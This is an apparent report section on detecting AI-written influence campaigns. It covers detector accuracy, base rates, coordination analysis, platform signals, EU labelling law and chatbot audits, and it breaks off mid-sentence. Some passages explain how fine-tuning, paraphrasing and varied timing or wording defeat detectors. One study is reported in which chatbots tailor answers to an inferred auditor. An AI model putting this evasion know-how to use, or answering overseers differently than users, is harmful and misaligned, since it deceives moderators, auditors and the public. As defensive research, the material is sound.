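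The record is good evidence when it is present. But a screenshot doesn't preserve it, and most pictures never had one, so its absence means very little. A picture with a valid record can also still be used to mislead. A real photograph of black smoke over a foreign incinerator would pass every check, even if it were captioned as the plant in the next valley.

### Accuracy on short posts

Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4 percent. All three caught nearly everything that recent models wrote from a simple prompt. When the models imitated an author after reading five samples, the detectors missed 10 to 18 percent of the passages overall and 24 to 29 percent of the scientific ones.

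Most comments are much shorter than 500 words. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on text from reviews, blogs and news articles, including some passages of under 50 words. On these short passages, Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5 percent of the human-written ones in any genre and missed few of the AI-written ones. GPTZero missed between 0 and 44 percent of the AI-written ones, although the highest figure comes from a handful of news passages.

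Detectors do worse on social media posts, especially when the operator has adapted the model. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, generated more than 500,000 Twitter-style posts on 11 controversial topics. GPTZero classified 94.5 percent of test posts correctly when OpenAI's standard GPT-4o wrote the AI posts from a description of a topic and stance. After the researchers trained GPT-4o further on real tweets, GPTZero's accuracy fell to 49 percent, which is no better than guessing because half the test posts were human. A classifier trained on the altered model's own posts got 72 percent right, but an operator would normally keep such a model private, so investigators would have no labelled examples of its writing.

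In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had AI models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users. They report the probability that a detector rates a random AI message as more likely to be AI-written than a random human one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Existing detectors scored 0.60 to 0.70. Classifiers that the researchers trained on the imitations reached 0.97, but only about 0.72 on messages from real Twitter bots.

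The detectors did far better when judging whole accounts than single messages. Averaging the scores of each account's messages raised the best result on the real bots to 0.99, and 20 messages per account were enough for about 0.97. Like the cryptocurrency network described earlier, these bots had revealed themselves in their posts. They also ran on older models, and Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that detectors may struggle with more advanced ones.

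Detectors did worst on posts about disasters. Zhou and Zhan tried 14 detector set-ups on 12,000 texts, half of them AI-generated, and got scores between 0.40 and 0.52 on the same scale. At a threshold meant to keep false accusations rare, the best set-up caught 3.6 percent of the AI posts. The task was deliberately hard, because half of the human posts had been through an AI proofreader. Retraining part of another detector on posts from other disasters raised its score to 0.82, but much of this came from superficial differences. Seven features such as hashtags, links and length were enough to score 0.78 at telling original human posts from factual AI ones. Such a detector could fail if an operator formatted posts differently.

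Paraphrasing affects some detectors much more than others. Jabarian and Imas put their AI passages through a commercial tool that rewrites text to seem human. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors* (2025) used text from the Chinese model DeepSeek and found that a similar rewrite lowered the accuracy of three detectors to between 52 and 71 percent.

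Detection also depends on which model wrote the text. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), Fast-DetectGPT could reliably detect comments from only one of the models tested, GPT-4o, while Binoculars could also detect comments from Claude Sonnet 4.

Studies can report very different false positive rates for the same detector. Jabarian and Imas found that a free classifier trained on the output of OpenAI's old GPT-2 model flagged 95 percent of human passages at a threshold of 0.5. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) tested what appears to be the same detector at the same threshold on 59,947 Reddit posts and found that it flagged 1.7 percent. A gap that large probably comes from how the researchers set up the detector. The Reddit study also found that the detector flagged 1.9 percent of posts by people who were probably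 autistic, compared with 1.5 percent of general posts, though the study could not rule out that some of the posts were AI-written.

### Why most flags don't point to a campaign

Suppose a platform has a million comments, and 1 percent of them come from a campaign that writes everything with AI. A detector catches 90 percent of AI text and wrongly flags 1 percent of human text. If no honest commenter uses AI, the detector flags 9,000 of the campaign's 10,000 comments and 9,900 of the 990,000 honest ones. Only about 48 percent of its flags are correct, because honest comments far outnumber the campaign's.

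Now suppose that people used AI to write 20 percent of the honest comments, perhaps to translate them or tidy the grammar. The detector correctly flags 178,200 of these as written with AI, but they have nothing to do with the campaign. Only about 5 percent of all flagged comments now come from the campaign.

| Honest comments written with AI | Campaign comments flagged | Honest AI comments flagged | Human-written comments flagged | Flags that point to the campaign |
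|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 0 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 2% | 9,000 | 17,820 | 9,702 | 25% |
| 20% | 9,000 | 178,200 | 7,920 | 5% |

Which row is realistic depends on the platform. Pangram analysed about a million posts seen by users of its browser extension and found that 13.8 percent of all items were AI-generated, according to *As social networks fill up with AI slop*. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports that 98 percent of the Reddit replies in the same data were human-written, which is closer to the middle row.

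A better detector solves only part of the problem. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, estimates its false positive rate at about one in 10,000, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*. At that rate, 99 percent of the flags in the top row would be correct. In the bottom row, still only about 5 percent of flags would fall on the campaign's comments. Even a perfect detector would do no better, because it would correctly flag 198,000 honest comments along with the campaign's 10,000.

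Machine authorship is therefore weak evidence of manipulation wherever ordinary people use AI. A flag multiplies the odds that a comment belongs to the campaign by 90 in the top row, but by less than five in the bottom row. Judging whole accounts, which worked well for Trokhymovych and colleagues, reduces mistakes about who used AI, but it can't distinguish a persona from a resident who has a chatbot translate every post.

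If the campaign had hired people to write its comments, the detector would flag about 1 percent of them. If 20 percent of honest comments were written with AI, it would flag nearly 19 percent of all honest comments. A moderator who treated flags as grounds for suspicion would then be more likely to suspect an honest comment than one from the campaign. This could easily happen, since the employees of the Russian front organisation in Latin America wrote much of its material themselves.

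Acting on flags alone can also hurt people a platform should protect. Zhou and Zhan give the example of a disaster victim who uses a language model to translate a plea for help, which a filter might discard. Trokhymovych and colleagues say nobody should use their detectors to ban accounts automatically. Dawkins and colleagues consider AI detection, in most cases, only one piece of evidence in a broader assessment.

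Machine-written political material is especially difficult to detect because people edit and translate it, or mix it with real quotations. In *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) therefore look for suspicious similarities across groups of messages rather than trying to establish who or what wrote each one. This approach is closer to the study of coordinated accounts.

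### Estimating how much text is AI-written

A detector that is too unreliable to judge one comment can still help to estimate the AI share of a million. Liang and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2024, which they applied to peer reviews of scientific papers. It treats a body of text as a mixture in which an unknown share α comes from AI and the rest from people. If *A*(*x*) is the probability that AI would produce a text *x*, and *H*(*x*) the probability that a person would, the probability of seeing *x* in the mixture is

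(1 − α)*H*(*x*) + α*A*(*x*).

The researchers estimate *H* and *A* from how often certain words occur in texts of known origin. They then choose α by maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the value that makes the whole collection most probable by maximising the sum of log[(1 − α)*H*(*x*) + α*A*(*x*)] over all the texts.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the word "pivotal" appears in 1 percent of human posts, 11 percent of AI posts, and 3 percent of posts in a new collection. The best estimate of α, the share of the collection written by AI, solves 0.01 + 0.10α = 0.03, which gives about 20 percent. Nobody can tell from this word which posts those are, since some human posts contain it and most AI posts do not.

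Researchers can correct a detector's count in a similar way. In the bottom row of the table, the detector flags 195,120 of the million comments, or 19.5 percent. It catches 90 percent of AI text and wrongly flags 1 percent of human text, so the estimate is

α = (0.195 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) ≈ 0.208.

That is the true share, made up of 198,000 honest AI comments and the campaign's 10,000. The correction works only if the error rates are right. If newer models had lowered the detector's catch rate to 50 percent without the researchers knowing, they would have estimated a share of about 11 percent.

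*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies a more elaborate correction to 5.1 million web pages. It combines two detectors and allows their error rates to vary with language, length and type of site. Pages from before 2022, when hardly any AI text was online, helped to measure how often the detectors mistook human writing for AI text. The paper estimates that about 24 percent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 27.5 percent on the least connected sites and 11.6 percent on the most central ones, such as Wikimedia and the European Union's site.

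Estimates for social media vary much more. In Pangram's data, AI had written about 41 percent of LinkedIn posts of over 250 words, roughly a third of longer posts on X, and about a tenth of those on Reddit and Substack. The data came from people who had installed an AI detector and agreed to share their data, and who were hardly typical users. Spero thinks the figures are a lower bound because such people probably avoid AI content, but he also runs a company that sells AI detection.

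In *Machines in the Crowd*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) found that only a marginal share of Reddit comments between 2022 and 2024 were AI-generated, with peaks of up to 9 percent in some communities. They counted a comment as AI-generated only if the detector was at least 99 percent confident, and they left out comments shorter than 250 tokens (roughly 190 words). The length cutoff excluded about three-quarters of the comments collected, including most of the short replies that a campaign might post.

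### What a rising share can reveal

A rising share of AI-written text means that people are writing differently. Investigators can also use the share to decide how much weight to give a flag, because the figures in the table depend on how many honest commenters use AI. But they can't tell from it how many of the new AI texts are manipulative.

Ordinary users have their own reasons to write with AI. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, scored nearly a million LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026 for AI use. Posts that scored higher than their author's other posts tended to get slightly more reactions and comments, mainly because they were longer. The heaviest AI users asked readers to share, comment or follow more often than the lightest users, and wrote about politics less often (1.6 percent of posts,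 compared with 5.9 percent). Most of this AI writing looks like self-promotion under people's own names.

A campaign can also be too small to show up in the total. The 10,000 campaign comments in the example raise the platform's AI share by less than one percentage point. La Cava and colleagues' data included r/changemyview, where the Zurich researchers secretly began posting AI comments in November 2024. But the highest monthly AI share La Cava's team found in any discussion forum was 1.28 percent, in r/politics, more than a year before the Zurich researchers began posting. No one could have expected the team's method to pick out a few hundred comments, some of which were probably too short for it to count.

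A sudden rise in the AI share of posts on one subject is more informative. If that share jumped from 5 to 30 percent in a month for posts about the incinerator, but stayed the same for posts about schools and football, a moderator would have good reason to look at the accounts. The rise might still come from a residents' group that had shared a chatbot prompt for writing objections.

### What labelling rules require

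The European Union now requires some AI developers and users to disclose AI use, which detectors otherwise have to infer. These transparency duties, in Article 50 of the AI Act, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). In its summary of the main duties, FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says that people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and that companies providing generative AI must mark its text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read.

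The Act requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to label them, and people who publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest to label that too. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Systems that were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. A voluntary code of practice recommends several layers of marking, presumably because any single one can fail.

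The incinerator consultancy would be breaking these rules if it operated in the EU, but an organisation that already hides behind 500 invented people is unlikely to label their posts. The rules have more effect on honest companies, which could help investigators indirectly. If 90 percent of the honest AI comments in the example carried a mark and the campaign's did not, a perfect detector that ignored marked comments would flag 19,800 honest ones and the campaign's 10,000. About a third of the flagged comments would then be the campaign's, instead of 5 percent. But short comments can't carry a reliable watermark, so this is more likely to work for full-length articles, like those on the French agency's fake news sites.

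## Detecting coordination between accounts

Coordination detectors compare accounts with one another and look for behaviour too similar to be independent, such as 30 accounts posting the same obscure link in one afternoon. This can work even when the accounts post only 20-word comments, which may be too short for any detector to judge individually. It can catch accounts run by paid staff as well as by software, but it can't establish who runs them or why.

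### The standard method

In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020), Pacheco, Hui and colleagues set out a procedure that many researchers still follow. The investigator starts with a guess about what a campaign would do, such as promoting certain web pages, and lists the pages that each account posted. The investigator removes accounts that posted very few pages, because they could match another account by chance, then gives rare pages more weight than popular ones and scores each pair of accounts for similarity. Finally, the investigator keeps the strongest matches and looks for groups of accounts that they connect.

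Suppose that 1,000 accounts are active on one of the forums in the incinerator example. A page that *n* of them have posted gets a weight of log₁₀(1,000/*n*). A hundred accounts have posted the council's planning notice and a hundred have posted a football report, so each of those pages has a weight of 1. Only ten accounts have posted a trade magazine's article about emissions, ten a blog about house prices near a Danish incinerator, and ten a jam recipe. Each of those has a weight of 2. Four of the accounts look like this:

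| Account | Notice | Football | Emissions | House prices | Jam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The usual score is cosine similarity. For accounts with weights *a* and *b*, it is

similarity = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ *aᵢ*² × √Σ *bᵢ*²),

which runs from 0 for accounts with nothing in common to 1 for accounts with identical habits. A and B score (4 + 4)/(3 × 3), or 0.89. The next most similar pair is C and D, who have only the council notice in common and score 0.32. Without the weights, the two scores would have been 0.67 and 0.50, so discounting popular pages makes the suspicious pair stand out much more.

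An investigator who keeps only scores above 0.5 is left with one match, between A and B, which form the only cluster. If B also matched a fifth account, all three would belong to the same cluster, even if A and the fifth account had nothing in common. In practice, two or three pages per account would be far too little evidence. When Pacheco and colleagues studied retweets about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in Syria, they excluded accounts with fewer than ten retweets. They also recommend that a person inspect each suspicious cluster.

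The same procedure works with other kinds of behaviour, including images, sequences of hashtags and the half-hour periods in which accounts post. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) builds five networks, based on retweets, hashtags, web links, vocabulary and images, and merges them into one.

### How much similarity chance would produce

The cut-off of 0.5 in the example was arbitrary. In the White Helmets study, Pacheco and colleagues kept the top 0.5 percent of matches. A rule like that always keeps some matches, even if every account is honest. A thousand accounts form 499,500 pairs, so if every pair had at least a little in common, the rule would keep about 2,500 of them. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) adds a second filter, which keeps only accounts that match many other well-connected accounts. This favours tightly knit groups, but investigators still wouldn't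 know how often honest users would form one.

To answer that question, we can use a chance model in which the forum's users choose what to post independently. Ten of the 1,000 users posted the emissions article and ten posted the house-price blog, so each user had a 1 percent chance of posting each page. The probability that two particular accounts both posted both pages is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. Across all 499,500 pairs, the expected number of such matches is 0.005, so the match between A and B is surprising. By the same calculation, about 50 pairs would match on both the council notice and the football report, so those matches are not grounds for suspicion.

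Pacheco and colleagues left a test of this kind to future work. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) provides one that also adjusts for how active each account is, since someone who posts 200 links a week will overlap with many people. The model estimates how likely each pair is to be that similar by chance, and the researchers multiply these probabilities across retweets, hashtags and links. Two pairs with about the same similarity can get very different probabilities. However, the method only modestly improved the detection of coordinated accounts.

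One weakness is that researchers have to estimate a page's popularity from data that may include the campaign's own posts. If all 500 of the consultancy's personas posted the house-price blog, it would look popular, and two accounts that both posted it would seem less suspicious.

### Fans, activists and viral events

A more serious problem is that honest people don't choose what to post independently. Suppose that only 50 residents follow the incinerator dispute closely, and that everyone who posted the two obscure pages is one of them. Within this group, each person has a 20 percent chance of posting each page, rather than 1 percent. The probability that a given pair posted both is 0.2⁴, or 0.0016, and 50 people form 1,225 pairs. On average, about two pairs would match even without coordination, so A and B could easily be neighbours who both follow the dispute.

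The new chance model doesn't account for topics, communities or timing, so it could make this mistake. An investigator can try to correct for shared interests by comparing A and B only with other accounts in the dispute. But there may be few of these, and if the campaign is large, many of them may be personas.

Fans of a band who all repost its announcement within a minute show the same pattern as accounts in a manipulation campaign, as do people reacting to a goal or an air strike. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes coordinated behaviour, which is exceptional similarity, from coordinated inauthentic behaviour. It uses data from the 2019 British election, in which researchers had labelled accounts as coordinated if they were among the most similar 1 percent of matches. Di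 Marco and colleagues say the label doesn't mean the accounts were fake, because the data could not establish that.

Activists often coordinate openly. In Pacheco and colleagues' study of hashtags before the 2018 American midterm elections, the largest cluster on one day contained 404 accounts, all of which had posted through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. The smallest clusters were pairs of accounts. One pair promoted an online casino, and another promoted candidates endorsed by an animal-welfare group. Strangers can also look coordinated when they use a button on a news website to share a ready-made message.

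Finding clusters on both sides of a dispute doesn't establish whether the accounts belong to a manipulation campaign. Among accounts that posted images of the 2019 Hong Kong protests, Pacheco and colleagues found three suspicious clusters totaling 315 accounts, one supporting the protests and two opposing them. Many of the accounts behaved like humans. The main clusters in *Israel-Hamas War on X* contain 542 accounts, about 1.1 percent of those with any measured similarity, and the researchers describe them only as potential "campaigns or factions".

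### Tests on real campaigns

The cryptocurrency network that Indiana University researchers found in 2023 became a standard test. They named it fox8 after one of the websites it promoted. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) describes how they searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 9,112 accounts that had posted it. In a sample of 100, about three-quarters were probably people sharing ChatGPT's answers. But some of the rest kept linking to the same three websites, and the researchers collected all 1,140 accounts that did so.

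Botometer, the researchers' own tool that missed these bots, evaluates accounts one at a time. A text detector did better on the research data, with an F1 score of 0.84. (F1 combines the share of flagged accounts that are bots with the share of bots that are flagged, and 1 is perfect.) But when the researchers ran the text detector on 1,986 random accounts, it flagged 815, or 41 percent. They inspected the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious.

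The bots were conspicuous as a group. They followed one another in an unusually even pattern, and any two of them were about 12 times as likely to reply to each other as two accounts in a comparison group of people who had discussed AI. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) tested three coordination detectors on the network. The detector for shared retweets and the detector for synchronised posting both scored 0.99.

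That score is probably inflated. The human accounts came from older collections of tweets, posted years before the bots' tweets. Accounts from different years can hardly retweet the same news or post in the same hour, so the bots would have looked synchronised by comparison in any case. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) similarly criticises bot-detection benchmarks for often using random accounts for comparison. It recommends comparing bots with harmless users who post just as often, and testing detectors on later events and other platforms.

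The same detectors did much worse on 32 state-linked campaigns that Twitter had identified, where the comparison accounts had discussed similar topics at the same time. The retweet detector's average score fell to 0.53 and the timing detector's to 0.76. Half of the accounts in each test belonged to the campaign, so a detector that flagged every account would have scored about 0.67. The retweet detector scored at least 0.95 on four campaigns but zero on nine, presumably because those nine did not rely on retweeting the same posts.

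Ariyarathne and colleagues' own method scored 0.88. It turns each account's activity into a string of symbols for posts, replies, retweets and pauses, cuts the string into sessions, and measures how much each session differs from the one before. Genuine users change a moderate amount, while accounts in the same campaign tend to change in similar ways. The researchers tested each account after training the method on all the others, including the rest of its campaign, so the score measures how well the method can find more members of a known campaign. Because the pattern of change differs between campaigns, the method may do worse on one that nobody has found yet.

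### Tests with AI-written campaigns

When AI personas vary their wording, posting times and topics, each difference lowers the similarity score between their accounts. Harmless posts also dilute whatever the accounts still have in common.

BotSim, a simulated botnet, placed 1,000 accounts run by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini among 1,907 real Reddit accounts. A detector that used only the text was right 51 percent of the time, less than the 66 percent it would have scored by calling every account human. The best detector that also used the network of replies reached 90 percent. Part of this success was artificial, because the researchers had collected the human comments beforehand, so no human ever replied to a bot. When they altered some of the data to imitate people answering the bots, the network detectors' scores fell at first.

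*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) reports a more informative test. Researchers rarely know which real accounts are innocent, so they can rarely measure false positives. Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected about a million messages from 195 public Telegram channels covering the conflicts in Gaza and between Israel and Iran. They then used a language model to write posts for invented channels, which they added to the data without publishing anything on Telegram. Each invented channel produced ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus either one or four that promoted a fictional story.

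The table scores each detector on the scale used earlier for text detectors, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the detector compares | Where it worked | Where it struggled |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts: 1.00 | Reworded posts: 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared web links | Posts with the same link: 1.00 | Posts without links: little better than guessing |
| Timing | All channels within five minutes: 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours: 0.42–0.54 |
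| Similar wording | Reworded stories with distinctive names: 0.86–0.93 | Campaigns of only five channels: 0.63 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day: 1.00 | One campaign post a day: 0.87–0.94 |

The last detector converts each post into numbers that represent its meaning, so paraphrases and translations get numbers close to the original's. It caught every campaign with four promotional posts a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English, so rewording alone does not hide a busy campaign from this kind of detector.

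The scores for quieter campaigns would be of little use to a moderator, though they look decent. On average, at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. In the hardest case, where each channel retold the story in its own style, catching 80 percent of the campaign's channels meant wrongly flagging 16.6 percent of the real ones. If all 195 real channels were active, a moderator would have to sort through about 32 of them to find eight from the campaign. For the busier campaigns, the false positive rate was at most 0.3 percent.

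The detector's mistakes fell unevenly across political groups. In the hardest case, it wrongly flagged 27 percent of channels aligned with Iran, 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli ones. A detector based on wording made different mistakes during the war between Israel and Iran, wrongly flagging five of the eight Israeli channels, though a sample that small gives only a rough error rate. Channels that relay the same news agencies or echo one another were most at risk, and a platform that automatically removed flagged channels could silence one side of a political argument.

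Antonakaki and Ioannidis also put their campaigns into a simulated Telegram where language models ran the ordinary channels too, and every detector failed. The one based on meaning scored about 0.6, because the simulated channels were roughly 40 times as similar to one another as the real ones. This is partly a flaw in the simulation, since the same model ran all the channels. But if many more people let chatbots write their posts, real conversations could also become more alike, which would make campaigns harder to detect.

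### When agents coordinate by themselves

Language-model agents do not automatically behave like independent people. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a small social network with ten agents promoting a political candidate and 40 ordinary users. In one version, the agents knew only their goal. In a second, they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third, they regularly discussed and voted on tactics.

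The agents that knew only the goal already had a retweet similarity of 0.28, compared with 0.11 for ordinary users. This rose to 0.31 when they knew their teammates and 0.35 when they could vote. When the agents knew their teammates, they directed 96 percent of their reshares to one another, up from 82 percent. Their posts were also more alike in meaning, with a similarity score of about 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary users.

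Orlando and colleagues did not test a detector, but existing detectors look for these patterns. Their results suggest that an operator who gives agents a goal and lets them work unsupervised may get a fairly conspicuous campaign. However, nobody had told these agents to hide, and no platform was trying to catch them. The *TeleTwin* campaigns are a better guide to what a careful operator would do, since Antonakaki and Ioannidis deliberately varied the signals that detectors use.

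### Devices, registrations and payments

Outside researchers mostly work with public posts, but a social media company can also record each account's device, internet address, the email or phone number used to register, and the payment method for any advertisements. Better writing doesn't change any of these, so if the consultancy ran its 500 personas from 20 phones, each phone would connect 25 accounts, even if their posts about the incinerator were very different.

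The standard method works well with this kind of data. Thousands of strangers may post the same news article, but on a platform with a million accounts, very few devices have exactly 25 users. A shared device is therefore much stronger evidence of coordination than a shared article. It isn't proof, because families share tablets, libraries lend computers, and an honest marketing agency may run dozens of clients' pages from one office.

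Registration data can also expose accounts that have not yet posted anything. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, and believes their makers were probably storing them until they were old enough to look trustworthy. No text detector could have found these accounts because they had written so little. Payments can also give away an operator. For example, one network that targeted France and several African countries paid for most of its Facebook and Instagram ads in US dollars.

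Operators know that platforms look for connections between accounts. Meta reports that an Iranian network used intermediary internet addresses and separate devices to reduce the overlap between its accounts. Other operators hire freelancers abroad or buy accounts from people who create them in bulk. These precautions cost money for every additional persona, whereas a language model can write another hundred posts for almost nothing. Hiring freelancers and buying accounts also create new records, because freelancers need instructions and account sellers have other customers.

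### Meta's assessment and the changes on X

Meta's August 2026 report says that behavioural detection "remain[s] effective" against influence operations that use AI. Meta based this judgement, like a similar one in 2024, on networks it had caught, so it could have reached the same conclusion whether its methods had missed one campaign in ten or nine in ten. The report also says that the defenders' advantage is unlikely to last indefinitely, and that Meta had not yet seen threat actors use autonomous agents extensively.

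*More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a study by the technology vendor Two Six Technologies, gives some reason to worry. It studied pro-Russian and pro-Chinese inauthentic accounts on X from 2024 to 2026 and found that they cut their posting by about half. The accounts also posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones went quiet for a long stretch each day, as a sleeping person would. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russian accounts and doubled among pro-Chinese ones. Pro-Russian accounts used a median of six languages, up from two.

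Two Six identified the accounts using expert judgement and machine learning. Each account had to share pro-Russian or pro-Chinese content without admitting any connection to either government, and it had to be automated or misrepresent who ran it. The company reports an average precision of 86 percent, so about 14 of every 100 accounts it flagged were mistakes. Its average recall was 83 percent, so the models missed about 17 of every 100 inauthentic accounts in the test data, but nobody can calculate recall for accounts that no expert has recognised.

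The change in behaviour has several possible explanations. Two Six thinks operators are probably using AI to improve their posts and avoid detection. X may also have removed the most active bots, leaving slower ones without any operator changing tactics. Or the models may have misclassified more genuine users as fake in later years, which would make the average account look more human. The published summary does not distinguish between these explanations, though the increase in languages is harder to explain by removals alone.

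Both assessments can be right, because the accounts on X seem to be changing the public habits that outsiders use to detect coordination, while Meta can still use private signals that stay the same when accounts post less often. Both assessments also leave out well-hidden campaigns. Two Six excluded "deep cover" accounts that discuss only another country's politics, and it would not have looked at personas who talk about bins, schools and an incinerator.

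The accounts on X looked human, but most had little influence. Depending on the country and year, the typical account received one like, share or other response for every three to 50 posts. Each year about 15 pro-Russian accounts were exceptions, with tens of thousands of followers and an average of 17 to 22 responses per post. Some of those responses came from other inauthentic accounts.

### Agreement between unlikely allies

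If accounts no longer resemble one another, investigators could look for suspicious agreement between whole communities. He and colleagues argue that individual AI-written messages can look genuine while the campaign shows up only as a shift in the balance of opinion. In their simulations, adding 80 opposing agents raised the share of users against capitalism by 33.2 percentage points, a much larger shift than in the abortion debate described earlier.

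A shift like that could have many causes, so a detector would need to look for something more specific. Suppose the incinerator forums include groups for cyclists, motorists, shopkeepers and environmentalists, and that each has, based on past discussions, a 5 percent chance of taking up a new argument in a given week. If the groups were independent, the chance of all four taking up the same argument in the same week would be 0.05⁴, or about six in a million. If that happened, an investigator might check who introduced the argument to each group.

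The calculation fails if the groups have a common source. If the local newspaper put the argument on its front page, each group might have a 50 percent chance of discussing it, and the chance that all four would do so would be about 6 percent. An investigator would have to know what everyone had read, including private messages and newsletters. Researchers have tested parts of this approach. *TeleTwin*, for example, compares meanings across languages. But there is little evidence of how well the approach would work on real communities that usually disagree.

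A detector may also mistake people whom a successful campaign has persuaded for members of the campaign. In the simulated Telegram, some ordinary channels saw the invented stories and repeated them in their own words, and the detector then flagged several of these channels as part of the campaign. Real residents who came to believe the personas would resemble them in the same way. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest using account histories and the direction in which ideas spread to distinguish a campaign's own accounts from those of people it has persuaded.

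## Auditing chatbots and feeds, and who has the data

Coordination detectors need public accounts to compare, and a private chatbot like the consultancy's planning-advice service has none. Two neighbours who ask it the same question may also get different facts. To find out whether such a system steers people, researchers have to audit it, which means collecting many of its answers and checking whether they lean one way on average.

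A chatbot's answers vary a lot even when it has no information about the user. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 117 shopping questions three times each without logging in. On average, only 18 percent of the products named across two answers to the same question appeared in both, though inconsistent product names make this an underestimate. So someone who gets an odd recommendation can't tell whether it came from chance, a sponsor or something they told the chatbot earlier.

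A slanted answer can also look reasonable. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* that a writer can mention a speech's good reception before or after its controversial claims. Both orders are defensible, but a chatbot that always chose the order that favored one party would be biased, and nobody could tell from a single answer.

### How the audits work

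Auditors of feeds mostly use test accounts that differ in only one respect, such as political interest. They give each account something to watch and record what the feed recommends next. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and Aldahoul, 2025) describes 323 such experiments, in which hundreds of accounts watched about 394,000 videos. Accounts that started with Republican videos received about 12 percent more content matching their politics than accounts that started with Democratic ones. Differences in likes, shares and follower counts did not explain the gap.

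The method works only if the platform has learned the interest the auditor meant to give each account. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) found that passively watching partisan videos was not enough to teach TikTok an account's politics. An audit that didn't check whether the platform had learned these interests could report that a feed was neutral when the platform had failed to tell the accounts apart.

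Auditors often test chatbots with paired questions. Phan and colleagues ask a model for the same kind of argument about subjects on opposite sides of American politics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and a second model compares how the two answers frame them. A score of 100 percent would mean the second model found no difference in any pair. GPT-5.5 scored 38 percent and Grok 4.3 scored 25 percent. A low score isn't entirely due to bias, because some of the pairs aren't fully equivalent. A fair-minded writer might treat socialism and capitalism differently, for example.

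Chatbots may also answer auditors differently than they answer other people. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree. By default, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70 to 77 percent of questions. When the researchers added that the person asking was a conservative Republican, that share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. When the prompt didn't identify the person asking and the models were asked to guess who it was, they named a researcher, pollster or academic 94 percent of the time. A standard audit may therefore partly measure how a chatbot answers academics.

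One solution is to collect answers from real users' accounts. In data donation, people agree to share what a system has shown them. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a variation used in the last days before the American midterms. A browser extension sent political questions to ChatGPT through 160 people's accounts, twice with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Participants could hide any part of an answer before sharing it. Two AI judges then rated each answer's slant without being told whether ChatGPT had used its memory.

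With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by only 0.10 standard deviations, a very small shift, but some answers moved much further. When a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy asked about the Senate race, the judges rated one answer without memory as neutral and one with memory as strongly Democratic. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that audits using blank accounts will miss part of what users see.

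The most direct way to audit a chatbot is to read its system prompt (the instructions an operator gives the model before each conversation) or search its conversation logs, but outsiders can rarely do either.

### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose a fair shopping assistant would name a certain product in 20 percent of its answers, and the one being audited names it in 25 percent. An auditor who collected only 100 answers and found 25 mentions could not show bias, because a fair assistant would produce 25 or more by chance about 13 percent of the time.

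A common standard is a test that raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time and catches a real tilt 80 percent of the time. If *p*₀ is the fair rate and *p*₁ the real one, the number of answers needed is roughly

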